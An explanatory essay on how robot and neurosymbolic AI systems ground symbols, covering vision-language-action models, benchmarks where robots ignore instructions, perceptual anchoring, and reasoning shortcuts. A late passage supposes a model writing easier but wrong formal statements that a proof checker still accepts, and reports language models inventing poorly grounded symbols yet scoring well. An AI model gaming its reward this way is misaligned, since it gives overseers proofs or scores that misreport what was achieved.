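An image-and-text network turns pictures and words into vectors of the same length. It cuts each picture into small squares, or patches. If the patches are 14 pixels wide, a picture of 448 by 448 pixels gives 1,024 patches. Each patch starts as 588 numbers, because every pixel has a value for red, green and blue, and learned weights turn those numbers into a vector. Each text token also becomes a vector. Attention heads can then carry information from the patches that show a cup to the position of the word "cup". Developers train the network to predict the text that accompanies pictures, such as captions or answers to questions.

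A vision-language-action model also takes in the state of a robot's body and produces movements. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe one that the company Physical Intelligence built on top of Gemma 3, an image-and-text network from Google. It has three main inputs:

1. **Pictures.** Up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply the current view and up to five earlier ones, a second apart.
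2. **Joint state.** The robot reports the position of its joints, and the model multiplies these readings by learned weights to get a vector. If two joints read 0.5 and 1, and the weights for one entry of the vector are 2 and 1, that entry is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 = 2.
3. **Text.** This gives the task, such as peeling vegetables, and the next step, such as picking up the peeler. It can also ask for a given speed and quality.

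A smaller network reads the resulting vectors and produces the next 50 motor commands. It starts with random numbers and corrects them in five steps. If the right command for a joint is 10 degrees and the random starting value is −5, the network estimates that the value must rise by 15 and adds a fifth of that. It then estimates again, so the value goes through −2, 1, 4 and 7 to 10. The random start helps the network produce a single path when there are two good ways around a cup, since the average of the two would hit it. On most of the company's robots, 50 commands cover one second. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 and then uses new pictures to produce more.

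The model learned all this mainly by imitation. Training adjusts its weights to make the recorded movements more probable, given the pictures, joint readings and text that went with them. The recordings include clumsy and failed attempts, labelled for quality and mistakes. At run time, the developers always set these labels to top quality and no mistakes.

### What the camera and the body add

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of grounding. A robot model most obviously gains the sensorimotor kind, since training can tie the word "cup" to how cups look and to the movements that grasp them. It also gains a shorter causal link to particular things, because its states depend on light from the cup on the table and can change when somebody moves the cup.

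On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, whether those states refer to the cup depends on why training kept them. Imitation keeps whatever helps the model copy people's movements, which requires tracking the cup only if its position varied during training. Learning from success and failure comes closer to meeting their criterion. Physical Intelligence used this method for an earlier model, π\*0.6, which practised tasks by itself and improved from the results, much as Harnad's forager learns about toadstools by getting ill.

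This does not guarantee that the word "cup" affects the predicted movement. If the table always held one cup and the task was always to pick it up, the network could predict the movement from the pictures alone.

### Results on real robots

Physical Intelligence reports that π\*0.6 made espresso drinks for an entire day and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for hours without interruption. Practice could cut its failure rate by half or more. The later π0.7 matches specialised models like π\*0.6 without extra training for each task. It often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on a robot that has never done the task. Ai and colleagues say they cannot be certain which tasks are new, because the training data contain so many scenes and movements.

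Their best test of transfer was folding shirts on a pair of heavy industrial arms for which they had no laundry data. The model used a vertical grasp, which suits those arms, although the people who had demonstrated folding on a smaller robot often tilted the gripper. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who controlled the arms remotely and were also using them to fold shirts for the first time, succeeded 80.6% of the time.

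Two other developers reported results in 2026. *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* (Li, 2026) describes GEN-1 and GEN-1.5, from the company Generalist. After one demonstration of a new task, lasting 3 to 12 seconds, GEN-1.5 attempts the task with the objects in new positions and no change to its weights. In one trial, the robot had used a brush to sweep blocks into a bowl. When researchers replaced the brush with a banana, it swept with the banana. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable robot model. The figures for individual tasks below come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

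| Model | Task | Earlier model | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | Several simple tasks, on average | 64% | 99% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sorting parts in a car factory | – | 96% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Taking down a hanging mug | 29% | 75% |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

The rows are not comparable because each developer chose its own tasks. In the factory trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines, Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms while a second model kept track of the overall job. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the 96% covers. Even so, these are ordinary objects in working surroundings, without the painted edges that Shakey's team added.

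### Whether the words make any difference

A robot that folds a shirt when told "fold the shirt" may be responding only to the shirt. The usual benchmark for these models, LIBERO, is a set of simulated tasks in which an arm moves household objects. It cannot rule out that a robot is ignoring the words, because its tests repeat the training tasks with tiny changes in where the objects start.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes. One instruction was to pick up the salad dressing and put it in a basket. When the researchers replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm made nearly the same movements. When they put a can of alphabet soup in place of the dressing, it picked up the soup. When they took the dressing away, it closed its gripper on empty air. Models that scored above 90% on LIBERO fell to zero on some of the altered tasks. Moving the object by more than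 0.2 simulator units made two of the three models fail, because the arm kept going to the old place. Shakey did better by this measure because it kept its record of a box's position up to date.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied seven features of robot tasks, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. One model's success rate, that of π0, dropped from 94.2% to 15.8% with a different camera angle and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. Rewording the instruction did much less damage on average. To test whether this was because the models understood language well, the researchers gave them blank instructions, and the model OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, with both in view, success fell almost to zero and the arm tended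 to pick up the soup.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this more fully in *When Vision Overrides Language*. They kept the familiar scenes and wrote new instructions that the robot could have carried out there. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each model completed a task.

| Model | Usual instruction | No instruction | New instruction, new task done | New instruction, old task done |
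|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

π0.5 was more than four times as likely to do the old task as the one in the instruction. Its gripper touched the object named in the instruction in only 30.8% of attempts. When Fang and colleagues removed the old target from one set of scenes, the three models' average success at the new tasks doubled from 20% to 40%, so the models could do some of the new tasks but had been moving the arm toward the familiar object instead.

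The same thing happened on a real robot. The researchers placed three identical cups in a row and trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one for each of the others. The robot then went to the correct cup in 20% of attempts when asked for the left one and 30% when asked for the right one.

They also found a way to strengthen the instruction's effect. The program works out one movement with the instruction and one without, and exaggerates the difference. If the arm would move 10 centimetres to the right, towards the familiar bowl, without an instruction, and "pick up the cup" shortens this to 4, the difference is −6. Multiplying that by 1.5 gives −9, so the arm moves only 1 centimetre towards the bowl. With a separately trained network supplying the movement without the instruction, π0.5 touched the right object in 46.3% of attempts instead of 30.8%, and its success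 rate rose from 13.2% to 21.7%.

These models do use words when the training data make words useful. In most of LIBERO, the scene alone shows which task to do. But in one group of tasks the scene is always the same, and only the instruction identifies the task. There π0.5 succeeded 98% of the time with the instruction and 10.2% without it.

Broader training helps for this reason. The training data for π0.7 showed people putting rubbish in a bin and dishes in a tub. When Ai and colleagues told it to do the reverse, it did far better than the company's earlier models. It also did better on indirect requests, such as picking up the thing one would use to eat soup. The data showed food being moved from a fridge to a microwave but never the other way, and π0.7 did the opposite well only if a separate image generator first turned the instruction into a picture of the intended result. BusinessGhana's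 *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* quotes one of the developers, Shi, on an early attempt with an air fryer. The success rate rose from 5% to 95% after half an hour spent on a better explanation of the task, an improvement that is hard to explain unless the words matter a great deal.

*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a total score of 84.6% on LIBERO-Plus for π0.5, the same model that did so badly in Fang and colleagues' tests. But the changes in LIBERO-Plus's main test don't alter the task itself, so a robot that ignored the instructions could still score well. Some weaknesses also remain. The method in *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) copes much better with a moved camera than its predecessors did, but still succeeds less than 40%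 of the time when the arm starts in a different pose.

According to *RageVLA* (2026), the performance of strong models still collapses on LIBERO-PRO when objects move or the task changes. The paper's model gives the network that controls the arm a list of the objects in view, with the type and position of each. The model is small, with 0.21 billion parameters, and set the best results on the full benchmark for models of its kind. Changing a position in the list changes the arm's movement, so the arm does act on the list. Shakey had a similar table of objects and coordinates, but here a learned network fills it in.

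### Why word vectors and picture vectors line up

The robots' trouble with instructions is surprising because networks match words with pictures easily, to some extent even without being trained on the two together. Ramidi and Scharp reviewed the evidence for this and argued in February 2026 that such matching could explain how words get their meaning.

An entry in a text network's vector for "cat" does not correspond to the same entry in an image network's vector for a picture of a cat, so researchers cannot compare the vectors directly. They can compare the similarities within each set. Suppose a text network gives "cat" and "kitten" a similarity of 0.8, "kitten" and "truck" 0.2, and "cat" and "truck" 0.1, while an image network gives the corresponding pictures 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The numbers differ but come in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1. If the image network had made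 "cat" more similar to "truck" than "kitten" was, the last two similarities would have swapped ranks and the correlation would have been 0.5. In practice researchers use many more items. Another method is to find a single rotation or similar transformation that maps one set of vectors onto the other, then test it on items not used to find it.

Such a pattern can help a learner match new words to pictures. In one simulation that Ramidi and Scharp describe, a learner knew 21 words and their pictures and had to match two new words to two new pictures. It chose the pairing in which the new words' similarities to the known words best matched the new pictures' similarities to the known pictures. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and about 90% of the time when it knew 83 words.

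Ramidi and Scharp explain the likeness through the world that people experience. Mountains, trails and camping go together on a hiking trip, so the words appear together in what people write and the things appear together in photographs. On their view, a model's words have meaning because their patterns of use come, through human experience, from patterns among things. They argue that Bender and Koller's octopus, if it had a camera, could compute vectors for its own pictures and try transformations until one fitted the islanders' words. It could then work backwards from the word "coconut" to a picture of something it had never seen.

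They have their own doubts about the evidence. Training methods that spread vectors out in similar ways could produce some of the similarity, even when the vectors represent different things. Some standard measures also overestimate similarity.

The main difficulty for the argument about meaning is that a shared pattern does not determine what either set of vectors is about. Two dictionaries in two unknown languages would have much the same network of definitions, and someone who matched the networks would learn which words correspond but not what any of them mean. Ramidi and Scharp concede this in their version of the octopus, which must first know what one set of vectors refers to. The problem is clearer in their own example of dragons, where the English and Portuguese words have nearly identical places among their neighbours, and pictures of dragons sit near pictures of serpents and monsters,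 yet there are no dragons for the words or pictures to refer to.

They can answer that they also require the right causes, but then the pattern explains less. It can extend a connection to the world from vectors that already have one to others, as the description "horse with stripes" does for "zebra". In the octopus's case, the connection comes from light entering the camera.

### Brooks's expectation and the outcome

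In 1990, Brooks predicted that AI would master sensing and movement first and that reasoning would then be easy. He was right that movement was harder, but reasoning advanced first. In November 2026, AI systems proved VP ≠ VNP, while DeepMind's best robot model got rubbish into a dustpan about half the time.

But neural networks learned to reason without bodies, and language training has since helped robots, rather than the reverse. π0.7 began as a network trained on pictures and text, and was trained to control robots only afterwards. Brooks had warned that symbols without carefully built physical grounding would not fit a robot's sensors and motors, and the arm that reached for the soup when asked for tomato sauce is a fair example. However, developers have reduced this mismatch with more varied training, without first building insect-like robots.

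Another, simpler explanation for why reasoning came first is that people had already written down an enormous amount of it, while hardly anyone had recorded how hands move. Robot developers have responded by collecting data on movement. Li describes Generalist as having staked nearly everything on the idea that physical skill, like language, improves with more data and larger models. GEN-1 reached its 99% after the company had collected more than 500,000 hours of data, or about 57 years of continuous activity. Variety matters as well as quantity. Ai and colleagues found that removing the most varied fifth of their robot data hurt π0.7 on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

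In a 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued that humanoid robots will not learn to use their hands well from videos of people, because video leaves out touch. Part of his complaint applies to π0.7, whose inputs are images, joint readings and text, with no touch data from its fingers. But its results count against any strong version of his argument, because peeling vegetables and folding shirts are dexterous tasks by most standards.

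The ten operators who folded shirts by remote control presumably fold their own shirts without trouble, but they failed about one time in five when using the robot's arms and grippers. Some of those failures came from inexperience with the arms. The rest may be due to the hardware, in which case more recordings would not prevent them.

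## Systems that join neural networks to symbolic reasoners

Neurosymbolic systems join a neural network to a separate symbolic reasoner, such as a planner or a logic program, which applies its rules exactly to facts that people can read. Robot models such as π0.7 keep no such list of facts, because they turn pictures and words directly into movements, so a person can't look up what the network matched to "the tomato sauce". The reasoner can't connect its symbols to anything outside itself, so whatever supplies the facts must make that connection. Engineers have tied a planner's symbols to sensor data, trained a network through the reasoner, and had a language model write the reasoner's input.

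### Tying a planner's symbols to sensor data

Shakey's team wrote special routines to keep the symbol BOX1 consistent with the camera data, and later robot builders solved the same problem separately for each robot. Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000) treated it as one general problem in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*. They used the term anchoring for creating and maintaining the link between a symbol for a physical object and the sensor data from that object.

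Coradeschi and Loutfi, in *A Review of Past and Future Trends in Perceptual Anchoring*, describe an anchor as a record with three parts. It holds a symbol such as cup-22, the latest measurements that seem to come from that cup, and a best estimate of the cup's properties. A separate table links the planner's predicates to measurable values, so that GREEN might go with a certain range of hues. Three functions work on the anchors:

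- **Acquire** creates an anchor with an arbitrary name when the sensors detect something that matches no existing anchor.
- **Find** takes a description from the planner or a user and looks for an anchor or new measurement that fits it.
- **Track** attaches new measurements to the right anchor as the robot moves.

They tried this on a robot that patrolled corridors with a camera and an electronic nose. It detected two garbage cans, created the anchors Gar-1 and Gar-2, and drove up to each can to smell it. When the camera later produced new measurements of the first can, the program attached them to Gar-1 and kept the stored smell. Someone then added a third can and later removed it. Each time the robot failed to detect the third can where it expected it, the program lowered a "life" value in that can's anchor, and deleted the anchor when the value ran out.

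Gar-1 therefore follows one particular can over time without a person's help. The method is fragile, because a can hidden behind a trolley would lose life just as a missing one does, and the robot would then forget its smell. Coradeschi and Loutfi suggest a long-term memory for such cases. A greater limitation for grounding is that anchoring covers only individual objects. Coradeschi and Loutfi leave general properties such as "blue" to the symbol grounding problem. In the corridor, the robot worked out for itself which can was Gar-1, but its designers had trained the vision system to detect garbage cans.

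In *Anchoring of semiotic symbols*, Vogt (2003) tried to close this gap by having robots form the word, its meaning and its link to the object together, through language games like the one with the four lights.

### Training a network through a reasoner

A network can instead learn its symbols from whether the reasoner's answers come out right. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the example of a car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. Suppose the network looks at a picture and gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. The reasoner adds up the probabilities of all the combinations for which the rule says "stop":

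| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Rule says |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The probability of stopping is 0.92. If the right action was to stop, training adjusts the network's weights to raise this probability towards 1. The method is attractive because it can learn from recordings of what a good driver did, without anyone having to mark the lights and pedestrians in thousands of pictures.

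But the label "stop" does not indicate which symbol was right. Raising the probability of a red light by 0.01 adds 0.008 to the probability of stopping, while the same increase for a pedestrian adds only 0.001. If the picture shows a pedestrian and no light, training will mostly raise the probability of the wrong symbol.

### Right answers from the wrong symbols

In a smaller task, each example consists of two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. The network reads the images, and the reasoner compares the two symbols. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, the system still gets every label right, even though it has misread every image.

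| Images | Network's reading | Correct "differ" label | Label from the reading | Correct sum | Sum from the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The system gets all four "differ" labels right while assigning the wrong symbol to every image. More training data would not expose the mistake, because these four cases are the only possible ones. If the label is instead the sum of the digits, the same misreading gives wrong answers for matching pairs. For example, two images of 0 have the sum 0, which only two 0 symbols can produce.

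A network can learn to misread its inputs consistently, and the rules can still give the right label for every combination in the training data. Researchers call such a misreading a reasoning shortcut. Marconato and colleagues trace these shortcuts to the rules, the combinations that the data cover, what training rewards besides the right label, and which misreadings the network's design allows.

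Even in the 0/1 task, the sum rules out every misreading only if the same network reads each image separately. A network that processes both images together could swap "0, 1" and "1, 0" and still give the right sum. If *M* combinations of symbols share a label, such a network can assign them to one another in *M*<sup>*M*</sup> ways without changing any answer. Multiplying across labels gives 4 × 4 = 16 readings for the "differ" task, 15 of them wrong, and 1 × 4 × 1 = 4 for the sum, 3 of them wrong.

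More varied data can help when the training set has gaps. Suppose a network is trained only on images of 4 and 5 labelled with the sum 9, and images of 3 and 2 labelled with the sum 5. It could match both labels while reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding a pair of 5s labelled 10 would correct its reading of 5, and therefore of 4. Adding a 5 and a 3 labelled 8 would then correct its reading of 3, and therefore of 2.

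The exchanged symbols in the 0/1 task do have some grounding, because the network produces "1" exactly when the image shows a 0. The names just don't match what people meant by them, and an engineer could fix that by swapping them. A car that outputs RED LIGHT for both red lights and pedestrians has a worse problem, because renaming can't separate two things that the network doesn't distinguish.

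That car stops whenever it should under its original rules, but it can fail when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the same network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, where it would drive on with people in the road. Formal verification would not catch the error, because a proof that the car always stops for PEDESTRIAN applies to the network's symbol, whether or not that symbol tracks actual pedestrians.

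### SATNet and picture Sudoku

SATNet, a network layer that learns logical rules from examples, was an early test of whether a system could learn its symbols and its rules together. Its developers reported in 2019 that it solved 63.2% of new Sudoku puzzles given as pictures of digits, after training on 9,000 puzzles.

Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023, first released in 2020) found in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* that labels had leaked into SATNet's training. The training program compared SATNet's output with the whole solved grid, including the cells given at the start. This is harmless when the puzzle is entered as symbols, because SATNet copies those cells to its output. When the given cells are pictures, the comparison gives the network the correct digit for each one.

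Chang and colleagues removed the filled-in cells from the training comparison, because those cells had leaked the digits' labels to SATNet. Accuracy on picture Sudoku fell to 0%. Accuracy on puzzles given as symbols stayed at 97.6%, so SATNet had learned the rules of Sudoku. Even with the leak, picture Sudoku failed completely in eight of ten runs. Without the leak, the network never learned to read digits better than chance, and its answers were also wrong, so it had not found a shortcut to correct answers.

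Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021), in *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, repaired the system by first training the network on the pictures without digit labels. SATNet then reached full accuracy in a stricter set-up that prevented any label leak. Adding a "proofreading" step improved the system further.

### What the remedies cost

Labeling the symbols themselves is the most reliable remedy for reasoning shortcuts, and also the most expensive. In the worst case, annotators have to cover every combination of symbol values, and 20 yes-or-no symbols have more than a million combinations. In the August 2026 version of their review, Marconato and colleagues list which remedies removed every shortcut in published tests on sums of handwritten digits and on real driving scenes.

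| Remedy | Main cost or weakness | Digit sums | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label the symbols | Many annotations | Yes | No |
| Label a few typical examples of each symbol | Examples of a symbol must look alike to the network | Yes | No |
| Work back from the label to the likeliest symbols | May choose the wrong symbols | Yes | No |
| Train on a second task as well | More labels, and a suitable task | Yes | Not tested |
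| Rebuild the image from the symbols | An extra network, impractical for street scenes | Yes | Not tested |
| Reward the network for using all symbols evenly | No guarantee | Not tested | No |

None of the four remedies that researchers tested on driving scenes removed every shortcut. The 0/1 task helps to explain why two of them are weak: rewarding a network for using its symbols evenly, and rewarding it for being able to rebuild each image from its symbol. A network that has exchanged the two symbols already uses both evenly and could rebuild each image, so neither reward would correct it, but a single labelled picture of a 0 would. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) apply this idea in *Right for the Right Reasons* by comparing each new input with a few labelled examples of every symbol. This method needs far fewer labels, but a pedestrian half hidden by a van may not resemble any of the examples.

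Adding a second task can remove one shortcut and leave another. If the network trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 is also trained on whether the first digit in each pair is larger, the added task rules out reading 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, but not reading 3 as 4 and 2 as 1.

Engineers would like to know before training whether a task has shortcuts. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura and colleagues (2026) proved that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, which means that no known method answers the question quickly for every large task. Counting the shortcuts and finding the smallest change to the rules that removes them are also computationally hard. Checking whether any two symbols could swap meanings can miss shortcuts in which three or more symbols exchange meanings in a cycle.

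If every remedy is too expensive, a system can at least show which of its readings are uncertain. One method trains five to ten networks and rewards them for finding different readings that all fit the labels. In the 0/1 task, some networks would read the digits correctly and others would swap 0 and 1, so their averaged prediction would be uncertain for every digit. In a driving task, the networks would agree on green lights and disagree on pedestrians, so an engineer would know to buy labels for pedestrians.

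### Language models that write for planners and proof checkers

A language model can translate a request into the formal notation that a planner or proof checker requires, and it does not need to be trained through the reasoner. The symbols it produces are connected to things only to the extent that the model's own words are, because the reasoner adds no connection.

The reasoner's guarantees depend on the translation. Suppose a person asks a robot to clear the boxes out of room R2, and the model writes the goal "BOX1 is not in R2", omitting BOX2. A correct planner will find a plan that achieves this goal but leaves BOX2 in the room. The guarantee also assumes that BOX1 was in R2 to begin with, which the planner can't check without something like an anchor.

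Proof checkers such as Lean give a stronger guarantee, because mathematical facts don't change the way the position of a box can. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms by valid steps, whether a person or a model wrote it. Lean does not guarantee that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes, and a model formalises this as "for every prime there is a larger number". Lean will accept a very short proof, since adding 1 to the prime gives a larger number. It would also accept a valid proof about "primes" from a model that had defined PRIME as "odd number", because names make no difference to the rules, as with the bus program.

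A person has to check that a formal statement and its definitions match what was meant, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof. Someone checking the Lean proofs of VP ≠ VNP can let Lean check the steps and read how the files define VP and VNP. Reading the definition would not be enough for a symbol such as PEDESTRIAN, because it can't show what the camera and network respond to.

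The gap resembles a reasoning shortcut. If developers let a model write both the statements and the proofs, and rewarded it only for proofs that the checker accepts, a wrong but easier statement would earn the same reward as the right one. Marconato and colleagues describe a related 2025 finding by Stein and colleagues. Language models that had to name the concepts in a task and then write a program using them sometimes invented badly grounded symbols and still scored well.

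### Symbols grounded in a model's vector space

Chattopadhyay, Dandekar and Roy (2025), in *Learning and Reasoning with Model-Grounded Symbolic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, propose that a language model needs no separate reasoner, because ordinary language is already a symbol system and the model's vector space can ground it. They count a symbol as grounded if the model's use of it corresponds to consistent properties in that space that match its intended meaning.

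Consistent relations among vectors connect a word only to other words, so they don't solve the problem Harnad illustrated with his dictionary example. Requiring a match with people's intentions does more to ground the vectors, but it again depends on an outside interpreter. If a network swapped 0 and 1, its vectors would still be perfectly consistent, and only someone who knew which images were zeros could tell that the two were swapped.

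Their experiments test whether worked examples improve accuracy in mathematics, which has no bearing on grounding. They gave 100 mathematics problems to GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, used another model to mark the answers, and put corrected solutions to some of the failures into the prompt for the remaining problems. Accuracy changed by between −2.86 and +6.67 percentage points, and the largest gain was from 39 to 45 correct answers out of 90. Worked examples may therefore help a little.

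### Harnad's warning about a separate module

The hybrid system Harnad proposed in 1990 had no separate reasoner. Many researchers expected top-down symbolic work and bottom-up sensory work to meet in the middle. Harnad called this expectation "hopelessly modular" and thought the only workable route was from the senses upwards.

Anchoring connects a planner's description of an object to a camera's measurements of it. This works in a corridor with a few garbage cans because the designers decided in advance which measurements count as a can.

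Harnad's warning applies better to training through a reasoner, where people write the rule about PEDESTRIAN first and the network then has to find something in the pictures to attach to the name. His own scheme trains the network on the correct names, which is the same as labelling the symbols. This avoids the 0/1 exchange, but labelling is the most expensive remedy in the table.

Separating the network from the reasoner does not seem to cause these shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues report that systems which learn their rules along with their symbols can have far more shortcuts than systems with fixed rules, because a wrong rule can make up for a wrong symbol. A separate reasoner also makes mistakes easier to find. An engineer can compare the network's symbols with the picture and discover that it outputs RED LIGHT whenever someone crosses the road, whereas a network that goes straight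 from picture to brake outputs no symbols to check.

Harnad also doubted that there was any reason to build a free-floating symbolic level like a computer's software, since reaching it would mean "uprooting our symbols from their intrinsic meanings". He was writing about models of the mind, but engineers who pair a language model with the Lean proof checker want this separation, because a checker that ignores what the symbols mean can't accept a step just because it sounds right.
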